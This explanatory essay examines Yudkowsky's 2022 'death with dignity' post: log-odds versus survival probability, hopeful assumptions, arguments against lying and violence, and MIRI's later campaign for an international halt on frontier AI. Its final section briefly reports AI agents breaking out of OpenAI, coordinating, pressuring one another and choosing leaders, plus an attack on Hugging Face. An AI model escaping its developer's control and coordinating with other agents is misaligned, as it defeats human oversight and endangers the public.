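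If they stake a fraction f each time, a win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets their wealth grows at a typical rate of

0.51 ln(1 + f) + 0.49 ln(1 − f)

per bet, and this is highest when f is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. Growth is then slow, about 3,500 bets to double the money, but the gambler stays in the game. They don't have to care about the logarithm of their wealth for its own sake. It appears because each bet multiplies what they have, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying.

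Yudkowsky gave conditions under which the comparison holds. A person has to expect further opportunities to gain log-odds, but not later opportunities to gain a large amount of probability all at once. If things go well, the effort also has to last long enough for them to reach the part of the curve where each further gain in log-odds adds less probability.

The first condition matters a great deal. In a hypothetical case, humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and must choose between two plans. A cautious plan is certain to double the odds, which raises the chance to about 0.2%. A gamble has a 1% chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the overall chance of survival is 0.5%. If this is the last decision anyone will make, the gamble is better, even though its average log-odds are minus infinity.

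Suppose humanity can double its odds three more times afterwards, as long as any hope remains. The cautious plan then leads to a 1.6% chance of survival and the gamble to about 0.9%, so these doublings are enough to make the cautious plan better.

Yudkowsky's defence works as long as there is time for several more real improvements. That was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now for someone who accepts Jurkovic's dates and expects superintelligence around early 2028. As time runs out, the bankroll argument for patience gets weaker, though Yudkowsky has other reasons for refusing desperate gambles.

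Taylor replied by citing *conservation of expected evidence*, the principle that a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold tomorrow. If they expect to be more hopeful tomorrow, on average, they already have a reason to be more hopeful today. She said that someone who really expected to gain log-odds through repeated bets would immediately assign survival a high probability.

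Her point can be made exact for a pessimist who expects their forecast never to rise above 50%. Below 50% the log-odds curve is concave, so the average of their future log-odds cannot exceed the log-odds of their average future forecast. If they are consistent, that average forecast equals today's, so they cannot expect their log-odds to rise. If they also expect news that will change their forecast, they should expect their log-odds to fall on average.

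This is a good objection to treating log-odds as a running total that grows day by day. Taylor allowed that a causal model might avoid it, since the principle is rather abstract. Bits still work as a unit if a person counts them by comparing humanity's odds with and without their work. Suppose a research team expects to do ten good years of work, and humanity's chance of survival is 1% with that work and 0.5% without it. The 1% forecast already includes the work, so it should not rise merely because the team carries on as expected, but the work still adds about one bit.

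Taylor also saw why log-odds could be a useful guide. She compared them to WalkSAT, an algorithm for satisfying a long list of constraints. It changes one variable at a time, usually to reduce the number of broken constraints, although only an attempt that breaks none is useful. Similarly, designers of game-playing AI reward it for clearing levels or picking up keys before it can win. In each case, the smaller target gives some guidance when success is too far away to provide any.

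Yudkowsky then stated his position more plainly: "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." People pursue dignity only in the short term, until they are out of what he called the curve's basement. He added that the emotional reward is useful only if it encourages the same actions as the long-term goal. One reader thought the post should have included this explanation. The explanation answers the charge of incoherence, because the goal is now to maximize the probability of survival, and thinking in log-odds is a habit that usually serves that goal.

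### Maxipok, and a case where the goals disagree

If the final goal is the probability of survival, Yudkowsky's rule looks much like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier rule, *maxipok*, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the two rules ever led to different choices, and why he had used logarithms at all.

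Another reader took the post to be maxipok plus three claims about the state of the world. The first is that the default chance of success is very low. The second is that many plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance, such as starting a world war to gain a 2% chance of aligning AI, are fakes that people invent because they feel there has to be a plan. The third is that no available plan would succeed by itself, but some partial plans would help if a real one turned up. The reader's example was electing a president who reasons carefully, which would not solve alignment but would make a warning like Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs more likely to work.

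On this reading, Bostrom and Yudkowsky share a goal but measure progress differently. Under maxipok, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth the same as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. In log-odds, the first improvement is worth a full bit and the second less than a hundredth of a bit. This makes log-odds encouraging for a pessimist, but they can mislead anyone who is unsure how bad the situation is.

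Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is grim, with survival at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is mild, with survival at 50%. The overall chance of survival is 5.09%, and nearly all of it comes from the mild case. The researcher can work on one of two projects:

| | Adds two bits, only in the grim case | Adds one bit, only in the mild case |
|---|---|---|
| Change in that case | 0.1% to 0.4% | 50% to 66.7% |
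| Average gain in bits | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Gain in overall survival | 0.27 points | 1.67 points |

The grim-case project gains eighteen times as many bits on average, but the mild-case project raises the chance of survival about six times as much. The mild-case project is the better choice under both maxipok and Yudkowsky's long-term goal. A researcher who aimed only to gain bits would choose the grim-case project and give up about 1.4 percentage points of humanity's chance of survival.

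A commenter on the post had made the same point without numbers. When people maximize the probability of survival, it makes sense for them to favour actions that work if their model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve. When they maximize log-odds, that reason disappears, because a bit counts the same anywhere. Yudkowsky does hope that his model is wrong in a helpful way, so this is a serious problem for anyone who takes his unit as the goal. (It does not license people to assume the mild case is true, which he warns against separately.)

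The researcher can still use log-odds and avoid the mistake by calculating the overall chance of survival before converting it to log-odds. The grim-case project raises that chance from 5.09% to 5.36%, a gain of 0.08 bits. The mild-case project raises it to 6.76%, a gain of 0.43 bits, so both measures now favor the mild-case project.

The right choice also depends on how sure the researcher is that things are grim. Of these two projects, the mild-case one gives the better chance of survival as long as the mild case is at least about 1.8% likely. Below that, the grim-case project does better on both measures. So even someone who is 95% sure of the grim case would raise the chance of survival more by working on the mild one. Yudkowsky's post gives no such probabilities, so a reader who shares his outlook cannot tell from it which project to choose.

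## Why it rules out hopeful assumptions and broken ethical rules

A researcher can work on the mild case without believing it is the real one. People facing terrible odds tend to confuse the two, and Yudkowsky spent much of the April 2022 post on what happens when they do. His imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard good arguments that it can't work, but wants to act as if it will, since everyone is dead anyway if the arguments are right. Later the reader suggests lying to the public about how much hope there is, because the lie might bring in resources. Yudkowsky rejects both ideas. He thinks people reach them by miscalculating what is best for survival.

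### Acting as if the scheme will work

The case for the scheme has three premises:

1. Survival matters so much that people should do whatever gives the best chance of it.
2. The scheme can work only if some assumption is true, for instance that alignment is much easier than MIRI thinks.
3. If the assumption is false, humanity dies whatever anyone does.

If all three are true, people's choices matter only in the worlds where the assumption holds, so they should pick whatever works best there, however unlikely those worlds are. Let q be the probability that the assumption is true. If it is true, the scheme has chance a of succeeding and ordinary research has chance b. Their overall chances of success are then qa and qb, so q cancels out when we compare them.

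The trouble is usually in the third premise. When people say "we're all dead", they normally mean that the chance of survival is very small, and a very small chance can still outweigh an unlikely hope. Write a′ and b′ for the two chances of survival when the assumption is false. The scheme is better only if

q(a − b) > (1 − q)(b′ − a′).

Suppose the assumption behind the scheme has a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, the scheme has a 20% chance of working and ordinary research has a 5% chance. If it is false, ordinary research still has a 0.5% chance, but the scheme uses up people and money and leaves only a 0.1% chance. Overall, the scheme gives humanity a 0.30% chance of survival and ordinary research gives it 0.55%. Someone who rounded the 0.5% and the 0.1% to zero would have picked the scheme. Anyone who describes humanity's chances as "0%", as Yudkowsky does in the same post, could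 easily make that mistake.

Even when all three premises are true, they determine only which project to work on. They don't justify believing the assumption or relying on it in other decisions. The commenter Vaniver described someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. The evidence turns against the project, but the stakes feel too high to give up, so every later plan has to assume time travel is possible. The same person might have invented flying cars if they had chosen a less ambitious goal.

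Yudkowsky's main reply is that the worlds where humanity survives differ from the ones the reader imagines. In his picture, the survivors stayed ready for any kind of surprise, because the particular miracle somebody had bet on was much less likely to happen than a surprise of some kind.

A made-up example shows how this could be right. Suppose twenty different surprises might make alignment solvable, each has a 0.1% chance of happening, and at most one will happen. A team that prepares for only one of them, and would succeed half the time if it happened, has a 0.05% chance of success. A team that prepares in a general way might be able to use any of the twenty, but only one time in ten, which gives it a 0.2% chance. The general team has the better odds if it can use a surprise more than one time in forty. Yudkowsky offers no evidence about the real rate, and it might be lower than one in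 forty for surprises that take years of specialised work to exploit.

### How hopeful assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky also doubts that people stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. Suppose each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. After one assumption, there is a 20% chance that the person is planning for the real world. After five, the chance is about 0.03%. A scheme that was certain to work if all five held would have about one chance in 3,000 of working. A dull project with a 0.1% chance and no special assumptions would be about three times as likely to work.

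The combined probability of several hopeful assumptions falls more slowly when they share a cause. If alignment is easy, then current training methods may also mostly work, and a small team may be able to finish the job. Five assumptions that each have a 20% chance, and are always true or false together, still have a 20% chance of all being true. The 0.03% figure applies to assumptions that have little to do with one another, such as a technical breakthrough, a patient competitor and a helpful government.

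Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. One reader remembered the rule as "approximately once" and was slightly confused about the reasons for it. The limit doesn't come from the mathematics, since a second assumption is as sound as the first if it passes the same test with the probability that both are true in place of q. But people who reason this way seldom notice that they have made an assumption, so they never multiply the probabilities, and a limit of one is a crude way to make them keep track of their assumptions.

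Yudkowsky thinks they also overrate the schemes themselves. In a field this treacherous, he says, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no real chance. Even a plan he felt sure should work might have a 50% chance after all the unforeseen disasters. He gives no data for this discount, and anyone who applied it evenly would have to reject nearly every plan in AI safety, including an international halt. Experts can also be too pessimistic. Yudkowsky likes to recall that Enrico Fermi thought nuclear chain reactions were fifty years away, if they were possible at all, two years before he built the first reactor. He uses the story to show that AGI could come sooner than experts expect, but one reader pointed out that it could apply equally to alignment. That is a fair reason to keep working on alignment, though it doesn't help anyone guess which approach will succeed.

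His last complaint is that desperate schemes usually do harm. They take people and money away from more realistic work, and their inventors have often dismissed objections with the same "we're all dead otherwise". In the 2021 chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant asked about a milder scheme, in which campaigners would try to make the public very afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for if everyone died at the end of it. He expected officials to use the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first. He also worried that frightened people would block any project that could make use of a technical miracle. The participant replied that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that it had blocked the good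 uses along with the bad and pushed the science into other countries. He did not rule the idea out, but he said it resembled the syllogism "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done".

### Playing to an out

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, accepted nearly all of this but wanted a different slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, published the same month, he borrowed one from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which each player draws from a shuffled deck. An *out* is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two cards from the forty left in their deck. If they set up the board so that either card would win the game, they have a 5% chance. If they spend the turn limiting the damage, they lose anyway. So a good player plans for the 5%, knowing that the card probably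 won't come.

Ladish said this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a name that made him want to keep playing. He warned against betting on a particular clever scheme, and he rejected violent plans because most of them are stupid and unlikely to work. He said someone with no outs should look for some by searching for new approaches to alignment, talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. He told one reader that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require.

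Ladish also distinguished wishful thinking from working on one step of an unlikely plan, a distinction that Yudkowsky's post lacks. Any plan that saves humanity will probably need several things to go right, and Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. This involves as many improbable steps as wishful thinking does, but the researcher makes no assumption about the other steps and can change direction if one proves impossible. If a plan needs five things that each have a 20% chance, raising one of them to 40% raises the plan's chance from 0.03% to 0.06%. That doubling is a gain of one bit, which is what Yudkowsky asks people to aim for.

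Several readers of Ladish's post thought the comparison to a card game was dangerous. One wanted anyone who used the slogan to imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" at them. Unlike a card player, who can list the cards in the deck, a person worried about AI can list only the hopes they have thought of, and a drastic step that helps one of these may ruin several others. The same reader added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few people who misread the slogan could cancel out the good done by everyone else. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

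Another reader objected that life differs from a game in this respect. In a game, even the worst win is better than the best loss, so players should always play for their best out, whatever they must sacrifice. In life, a painful measure might be worth taking if it raised the chance of survival by two percentage points, but not if it raised it by only 0.02. Someone who asks only which out is best overlooks whether it is good enough to justify the sacrifice.

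Vaniver compared the plans he liked best to tidying up a codebase when you don't know where the bugs are. That is closer to what Yudkowsky means by dignity, and it suits a situation where nobody can name a specific way to win. Planning for a winnable case makes sense when someone can name it, estimate its probability, and weigh the plan's benefits by that probability against what the plan would sacrifice in all other cases.

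TsviBT, a LessWrong writer, does much of this in a 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children. TsviBT thinks alignment is too hard for present-day researchers and hopes that much more intelligent people could solve it or find another way out. One objection is that AGI will probably arrive before the children grow up. TsviBT agrees that the work is almost useless if AGI comes within fifteen years, and then estimates how much it would help otherwise. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and the work would make the world safe in forty years rather than fifty. The work then prevents catastrophe if AGI would have arrived between those dates, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, that probability falls to about 1%.

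Someone who found Jurkovic's forecast convincing could use the same method. If they were 90% sure that AGI would come within a few years and gave the other 10% to TsviBT's slower case, the work would be worth about half a percentage point. They could plan for the slower case while still believing it unlikely. The calculation does make the hopeful assumption that brilliant people would make the world safe by the fortieth year. If that has only an even chance of being true, the benefit halves again.

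TsviBT adds that people should look at what everyone else is doing, and asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on this. This is the best argument for letting some people make long bets. A community can back many unlikely hopes at once, even though one person can't, but the bets must not damage one another. One of Ladish's readers imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do a lot of random things at cross-purposes.

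### Staying with the hard problem

Within about a year, people were using Ladish's phrase for the mistake he had warned against. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake noticed that, as AI improved, some people had begun "playing their outs" by acting as if alignment were easy, because they thought humanity was doomed if it was hard. Leake asked them to stop. By "hard" she meant that MIRI's picture of the problem is right, and by "easy" that some part of it is wrong and survival is more likely.

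Leake judged the value of working on each version of the problem by multiplying the probability that it is the real one by how much good a person could do if it is. She thought the hard version likely enough, and her own plan for it workable enough, to continue with it. Someone with no useful ideas about the hard version, or with a special talent for improving current methods, could make the same calculation and choose the easy version. They would still be following her advice, as long as they had not set the probability of the hard version to zero because they found the possibility unbearable.

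Some of the people who answered Leake thought alignment was easier than she did. One argued that a new method of building human preferences into a model during its first round of training had removed most of the difficulty. Others replied that this did not address what happens when developers later train the model to act as an agent. Even if the first reader was wrong, they were not making a hopeful assumption in Yudkowsky's sense, because they had concluded from the evidence that alignment was easier than MIRI believed. Better evidence would be a stronger reply than calling their view undignified.

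### Lying and other broken rules

When everyone is about to die, ordinary moral rules can seem too small to matter. Yudkowsky's imaginary reader suggests telling people that all is well. The public would then stay calm and out of the way, and the reader's faction would collect money from supporters who thought it was winning.

Yudkowsky first replies that if good people lie when the stakes are high, nobody can learn anything from what good people say, and they lose the ability to coordinate with others or among themselves. When an unexpected hope appeared, they would have to persuade the people they had deceived to face reality and act on it, and those people would have no reason to believe them.

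His second reply is that the lie would not save the world. He says there might be something to argue about if breaking a rule would really lead to survival, but he knows of no such act. He writes that his "ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure" and concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be near while everything is failing.

He doesn't think that morality and good consequences conflict as easily as the reader supposes. His example is a suggestion to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some people at once count the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what would happen if everybody did it as consequences. Others count only the money that reaches the poor, and treat everything else as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. He advises the second group to give up expected utility and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

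Yudkowsky held these ideas long before his despair. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, from October 2008, he argued that evolution sometimes gave humans both a sincere belief that they were acting for the good of the group and instincts that turn the same act to their own advantage. A revolutionary can sincerely intend to replace a corrupt ruler and then become one. People should therefore distrust the feeling that breaking an ethical rule in a particular case serves the greater good. He wrote that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who had helped them, even if it is the right thing to do, because someone who concludes that it is right is far more likely to have made a mistake.

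A careful person can do better by following a flat rule against ethical violations than by trusting their own judgement. Suppose one in a thousand tempting violations would do good, and the person approves 90% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 temptations, they approve 90 acts that help and 4,995 that harm, so they are wrong about 98% of the times they feel justified. Nobody knows the true proportion, however, and if one violation in ten did good, two thirds of the acts they approved would be good and the case for a flat rule would be much weaker.

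### When the gain is tiny

One commenter on the 2022 post argued that people should break almost any moral rule if doing so raises the odds of success by even one in 100,000. The commenter reasoned that dignity won't matter if humans go extinct, because it exists only in human minds, and that people are judged by results rather than effort. This is a serious objection, because anyone who thinks survival is worth nearly everything has to explain why people shouldn't lie to improve its odds slightly.

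Vaniver answered that most people misjudge gains of that size and often get even the sign wrong. Suppose honest work on AI safety adds two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, and a deception has one chance in a thousand of discrediting all of that work. The expected loss is two in 100,000, which is twice the gain. To justify the deception, a person would have to know that risk to within less than a tenth of a percentage point, and people can't estimate their own reputations that precisely.

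When Yudkowsky pressed for examples of such desperate measures, the answers included a cartel of AI companies, a permanent halt to the supply of computer chips, and an electrode in a researcher's brain that a colleague would use to reward good work. The person proposing these admitted to being badly calibrated about chances below 1%. Yudkowsky asked whether they really planned to do the bad thing when everybody would almost certainly die anyway, even if it worked. He advised them not to damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

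Yudkowsky's record supports Vaniver's point. In 2022 he treated attempts to buy a few years as nearly worthless, but MIRI now wants a halt, which would mean controlling the supply and use of advanced chips. If someone who has thought about the problem for two decades can change his mind that much about whether buying time would help, it is hard to trust anyone's estimate of a gain of one in 100,000. But the same uncertainty weakens his confident claim that no rule-breaking act could help.

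Yudkowsky repeated that claim in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He condemned the attack and argued that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, just as killing puppies does not cure a child's cancer, no matter how desperate the parent is. He reasoned that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because a machine built in any country can kill people in all of them. If one executive or researcher disappeared, others would take over the work, and if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of the victims.

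A reader thought the puppy example made the argument too easy. An attacker picks a target who does have some influence on the AI race, so the argument needs the claim that other people would replace the target. Yudkowsky makes that claim, and he adds that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and of politicians, whose support it needs to get a law passed. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police.

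Readers argued about those statistics. One pointed to the American and Russian revolutions as violent movements that won, and another answered that neither took place in a country with modern police. A third had reviewed the research on protests and was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. A critic replied that few scholars want to publish a paper in favour of violence. The evidence that violence fails is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always does harm. Still, frightening the public seems unlikely to help a movement whose whole aim is an agreement between governments.

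### If the odds improved

Yudkowsky says he won't give up his ethics in exchange for failure, which leaves open whether he would give them up for success. Suppose someone would tell a serious lie only if it raised humanity's chance of survival by at least five percentage points. When the chance is 0.1%, a lie that doubles the odds adds about a tenth of a point, so they stay honest. When the chance is 50%, the same lie adds almost 17 points, so they tell it. If hopelessness were their only reason for staying honest, they would become more dangerous as the outlook improved.

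The 2022 post gives some grounds for this worry. Yudkowsky tells readers not to take the post as a promise to "play nice", though he mostly expects to, because he thinks there won't be any other options worth taking. He also accepts that some of his self-described fans may not be safe to be around, and says he failed to teach them whatever he knows.

His argument about trust holds up much better. If a lie lowers humanity's odds after all its effects are counted, it does so whatever the odds were to begin with, and it does more damage when there is more to lose. Halving the odds reduces a 0.1% chance of survival to about 0.05%, but a 50% chance to about 33%. The warning about self-deception doesn't depend on despair either, since people who think victory is within reach have at least as strong a motive to excuse themselves.

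In 2008 Yudkowsky had gone further and treated some promises as binding whatever the stakes. Asked whether a priest should break the seal of the confessional to save humanity, he said the answer was not obviously yes, because the penitent had spoken only in the expectation of secrecy. If priests would break the seal when the stakes were high enough, people with such secrets would not confess them, and the priest would never get the chance to save anyone. Readers took up the same question in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, a later discussion of another of his essays from that October. One reader said that a quotation made Yudkowsky sound as if he were choosing honour over the world, when he sees himself as choosing to have the opportunity to save it.

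By 2026 the argument from failure rested less on low odds and more on how the AI industry works. If others would carry on the work, violence against one person or company would be as useless at a 50% chance of survival as at 0.1%. This doesn't rule out lying, because a successful lie to a government might help bring about a treaty, which Yudkowsky now thinks could save everyone. His argument against lying has to rest on trust. He wants the great powers to tell one another plainly that they would destroy a forbidden datacentre, and he thinks wars have started because a leader misread such a warning. Governments could hardly rely on these warnings if they learned that the campaigners who persuaded them to sign the treaty were willing to lie about the danger.

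## What its authors have recommended and done

In April 2022, Yudkowsky did not recommend the treaty he now wants. He treated the problem as not primarily social or political, because he thought that if the careful companies stopped, another one would soon destroy the world anyway. Readers who agreed with him wondered what they should do instead. One complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect almost every approach to alignment to fail but never said what followed from that, and that some people in the field felt he had abandoned them.

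### The advice of 2022

Rob Bensinger answered that he wanted people in the field to think more clearly by practising better reasoning, talking honestly and fairly openly, and building better models of the parts of the world that matter. He wanted them to help machine-learning researchers and academic scientists do the same, and to work out why informed people disagreed so much about the danger. He also wanted more attempts at the alignment problem, especially new ones. He thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody could see what current models were doing inside, so he favoured finding better ways to understand them, or building AI in other ways that would make it easier to understand. Someone who couldn't do such work might recruit people who could, such as physicists with a fresh view of the problem.

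The rest of the list was about preparing for a surprise. Bensinger suggested thinking through the plausible miracles, what evidence would quickly convince people that one was real, and what they should do then. He also wanted teams that could use a miracle when it came, for example by turning an AI safety group like Redwood Research into one of the best in the world at running machine-learning experiments. Settling the evidence beforehand is good practice because it makes people less likely to mistake a hope for a real miracle, though Yudkowsky's post doesn't spell out this step.

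Nothing on the list involves governments or the general public. Bensinger thought a crucial surprise was most likely to come from alignment research, though he allowed that Yudkowsky might disagree. Within a year, a political surprise led MIRI to change its plans.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Malo Bourgon attended a US Senate forum. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom while senators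 and their staff took notes, something MIRI had not expected.

At the start of 2024, Bourgon explained MIRI's new strategy, which was to put policy first, use public communications to support that work, and continue some research. MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and slightly more hopeful that governments might act. Most of MIRI's researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn on how long it would take to reach AGI. Their median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

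A small model helps explain why pessimists in particular would choose it. Let h be the chance of a halt, s the chance of survival if there is one, and r the chance of survival if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

P = hs + (1 − h)r,

so each percentage point added to h is worth s − r of a point. Suppose a pessimist thinks r is 0.5% and s is 50%. If campaigning raises the chance of a halt from 2% to 3%, the chance of survival goes from about 1.5% to 2.0%, a gain of 0.42 bits. To get the same gain from alignment research without a halt, researchers would have to double r. Now take an optimist who thinks r is 80% and s is 90%. The same campaign moves their estimate from 80.2% to 80.3%, which is less than a hundredth of a bit. Christiano hoped that people with different forecasts could agree on how many bits a piece of work is worth, but here they differ by a factor of more than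 forty. Much of the quarrel over whether to campaign for a halt may therefore come from the quarrel over r.

The pessimist's sum also works only if s is fairly high, which depends on what people would do with the time. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what the point of a two-year delay would be if everyone died at the end of it. By 2024 he and Soares thought humans should use the time to produce much more intelligent people, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to them. TsviBT's hopes for reprogenetics rest on the same reasoning. Readers of the announcement objected that copying minds was probably many decades away, and one feared that a copied person with vastly greater powers might destroy everyone else by accident. If copying minds takes that long, a pause of a few years would achieve very little, but MIRI's halt has no fixed length and would last until humanity's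 understanding of the problem had changed drastically.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the plan, and the announcement included their dissent. The dissenter argued that research was what MIRI did best over the longer run, and that it should turn to technical work that supports regulation, such as safety standards. They also wanted MIRI to aim at government science advisers and decision-makers inside the AI companies, who they thought would want evidence more than philosophical arguments. MIRI later did technical work on governance, which was part of what the dissenter wanted. An outside reader was harsher and predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research, though nobody seems to have counted the researchers who were put off.

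The episode also tests Yudkowsky's claim that general preparation is useful. MIRI had prepared for a technical miracle, and its team was mostly researchers. When a political opening came, it had to find writers and spokespeople, and it named a staff shortage as the main limit on its communications. Two decades of arguing in public probably helped it more than any laboratory would have.

### Plain speaking and a short book

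In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would be enough. Its communications manager worried that ordinary lawmaking would weaken a strong bill into a useless compromise, and thought policymakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that these systems would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI made the smaller request that governments and companies set up an *off-switch*, meaning the international agreements, controls on computing power and working procedures they would need to halt dangerous projects, even if they weren't yet ready to halt any.

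Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because many others were already offering a diplomatic version, including people who agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that cautious language would never win support for such a drastic measure. This continues the 2022 post's argument against lying, where the purpose of honesty was to let people trust one another if a hope appeared. The strategy also needs bluntness to persuade officials, some of whom may stop listening. MIRI accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

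Some readers were not persuaded either. One, who put the chance of extinction below 20%, thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments, and complained that MIRI rarely made predictions that others could check before extinction. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third pointed out that those scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they didn't. It seems reasonable to ask for similar nearer-term forecasts from people who want governments to close down an industry.

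The strategy already listed a short, powerful book for general audiences, with a detailed online reference for whatever the book left out. Both appeared in 2025, the book under the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI described the book as the focus of its efforts to raise the alarm, along with public appearances and many conversations with policymakers. MIRI wanted politicians to understand the danger and voters to ask them to act on it.

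The book reached people outside the usual circle. Yudkowsky and colleagues report praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. In *Announcing* (2026), a June post, MIRI adds that Neil deGrasse Tyson closed a public debate, with Soares on the panel, by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI had also wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky, and Soares seems to have taken on much of that role. None of this amounts to a government agreeing to negotiate. The campaign may also have alienated some safety researchers, since Collier describes MIRI as increasingly isolated and says its official stance is that the rest of the field is deluded about how doomed humanity is.

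### The draft agreement

In May 2025, MIRI published a research agenda on AI governance that describes the strategic situation and lists questions that needed work. That November, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out an example of the treaty MIRI wants. Its two central provisions limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research. The training limits are thresholds measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does while training a model. Signatories would also have to verify one another's compliance, which MIRI notes is easier if they know where AI chips are and how their owners use them.

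In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier observes that frontier training runs use tens of thousands. A run that took 20,000 chips three months would take eight chips 625 years. An owner at the limit could therefore do plenty of ordinary computing but couldn't come close to training a frontier model.

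That protection would weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. If each year they halved the computing needed for the same model, the 625 years would shrink to about seven months after a decade. A halt that has to last for decades can't rely on counting chips alone, which is a strong reason to restrict research as well. The restriction on research is also probably the harder provision to accept. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which is harder for inspectors to find than a building full of chips, so a government that wanted to stop people from working on it would have to watch scientists as well as machines.

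In its 2024 strategy, MIRI acknowledges that a permanent halt would be tragic, because never building smarter-than-human AI would waste so much potential. It wants people to build such systems once they know how to do it safely. Bourgon conceded that regulators might struggle to tell when that point had come. A treaty with no clear test for ending it could therefore last much longer than its supporters want. Human enhancement appealed to Soares partly because officials could more easily judge whether it had worked.

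Enforcement could kill people. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports a podcast interview in which Soares compared AI to Iran's uranium enrichment sites, which the United States has bombed. He said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if Canada were trying to build superintelligence and had a real chance of success. His choice of a friendly neighbour shows that he would want the rule to bind everyone. Yudkowsky's argument against private violence does not rule out such strikes, because he thinks a state enforcing a law that applies everywhere can succeed where a lone attacker cannot.

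MIRI also supports much smaller measures. Eleven days before it released the draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team called a US Senate bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI an exciting step towards preventing catastrophe. MIRI says that nothing less than a shutdown will save humanity. On that view, a smaller law helps only if it makes a later shutdown more likely. It may do so by giving officials the means to inspect AI projects, but it may also make a shutdown less likely by letting them feel that they have dealt with the problem.

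### What they expected and asked for in late 2026

In the September 2026 anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI as several successive groups that debated, pressured one another, chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves for the rest. They also say OpenAI was only partly open about these events at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse they had been.

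Soares nevertheless found some hope in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gioino, he thought it had shown parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. In an update from that autumn, MIRI says that a global conversation on AI has begun, and points to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In 2022 Yudkowsky had expected managers to hear a clear warning, find reasons to ignore it and carry on, and he had expected almost nobody else to listen. His prediction about managers has held up better, since the companies did carry on.

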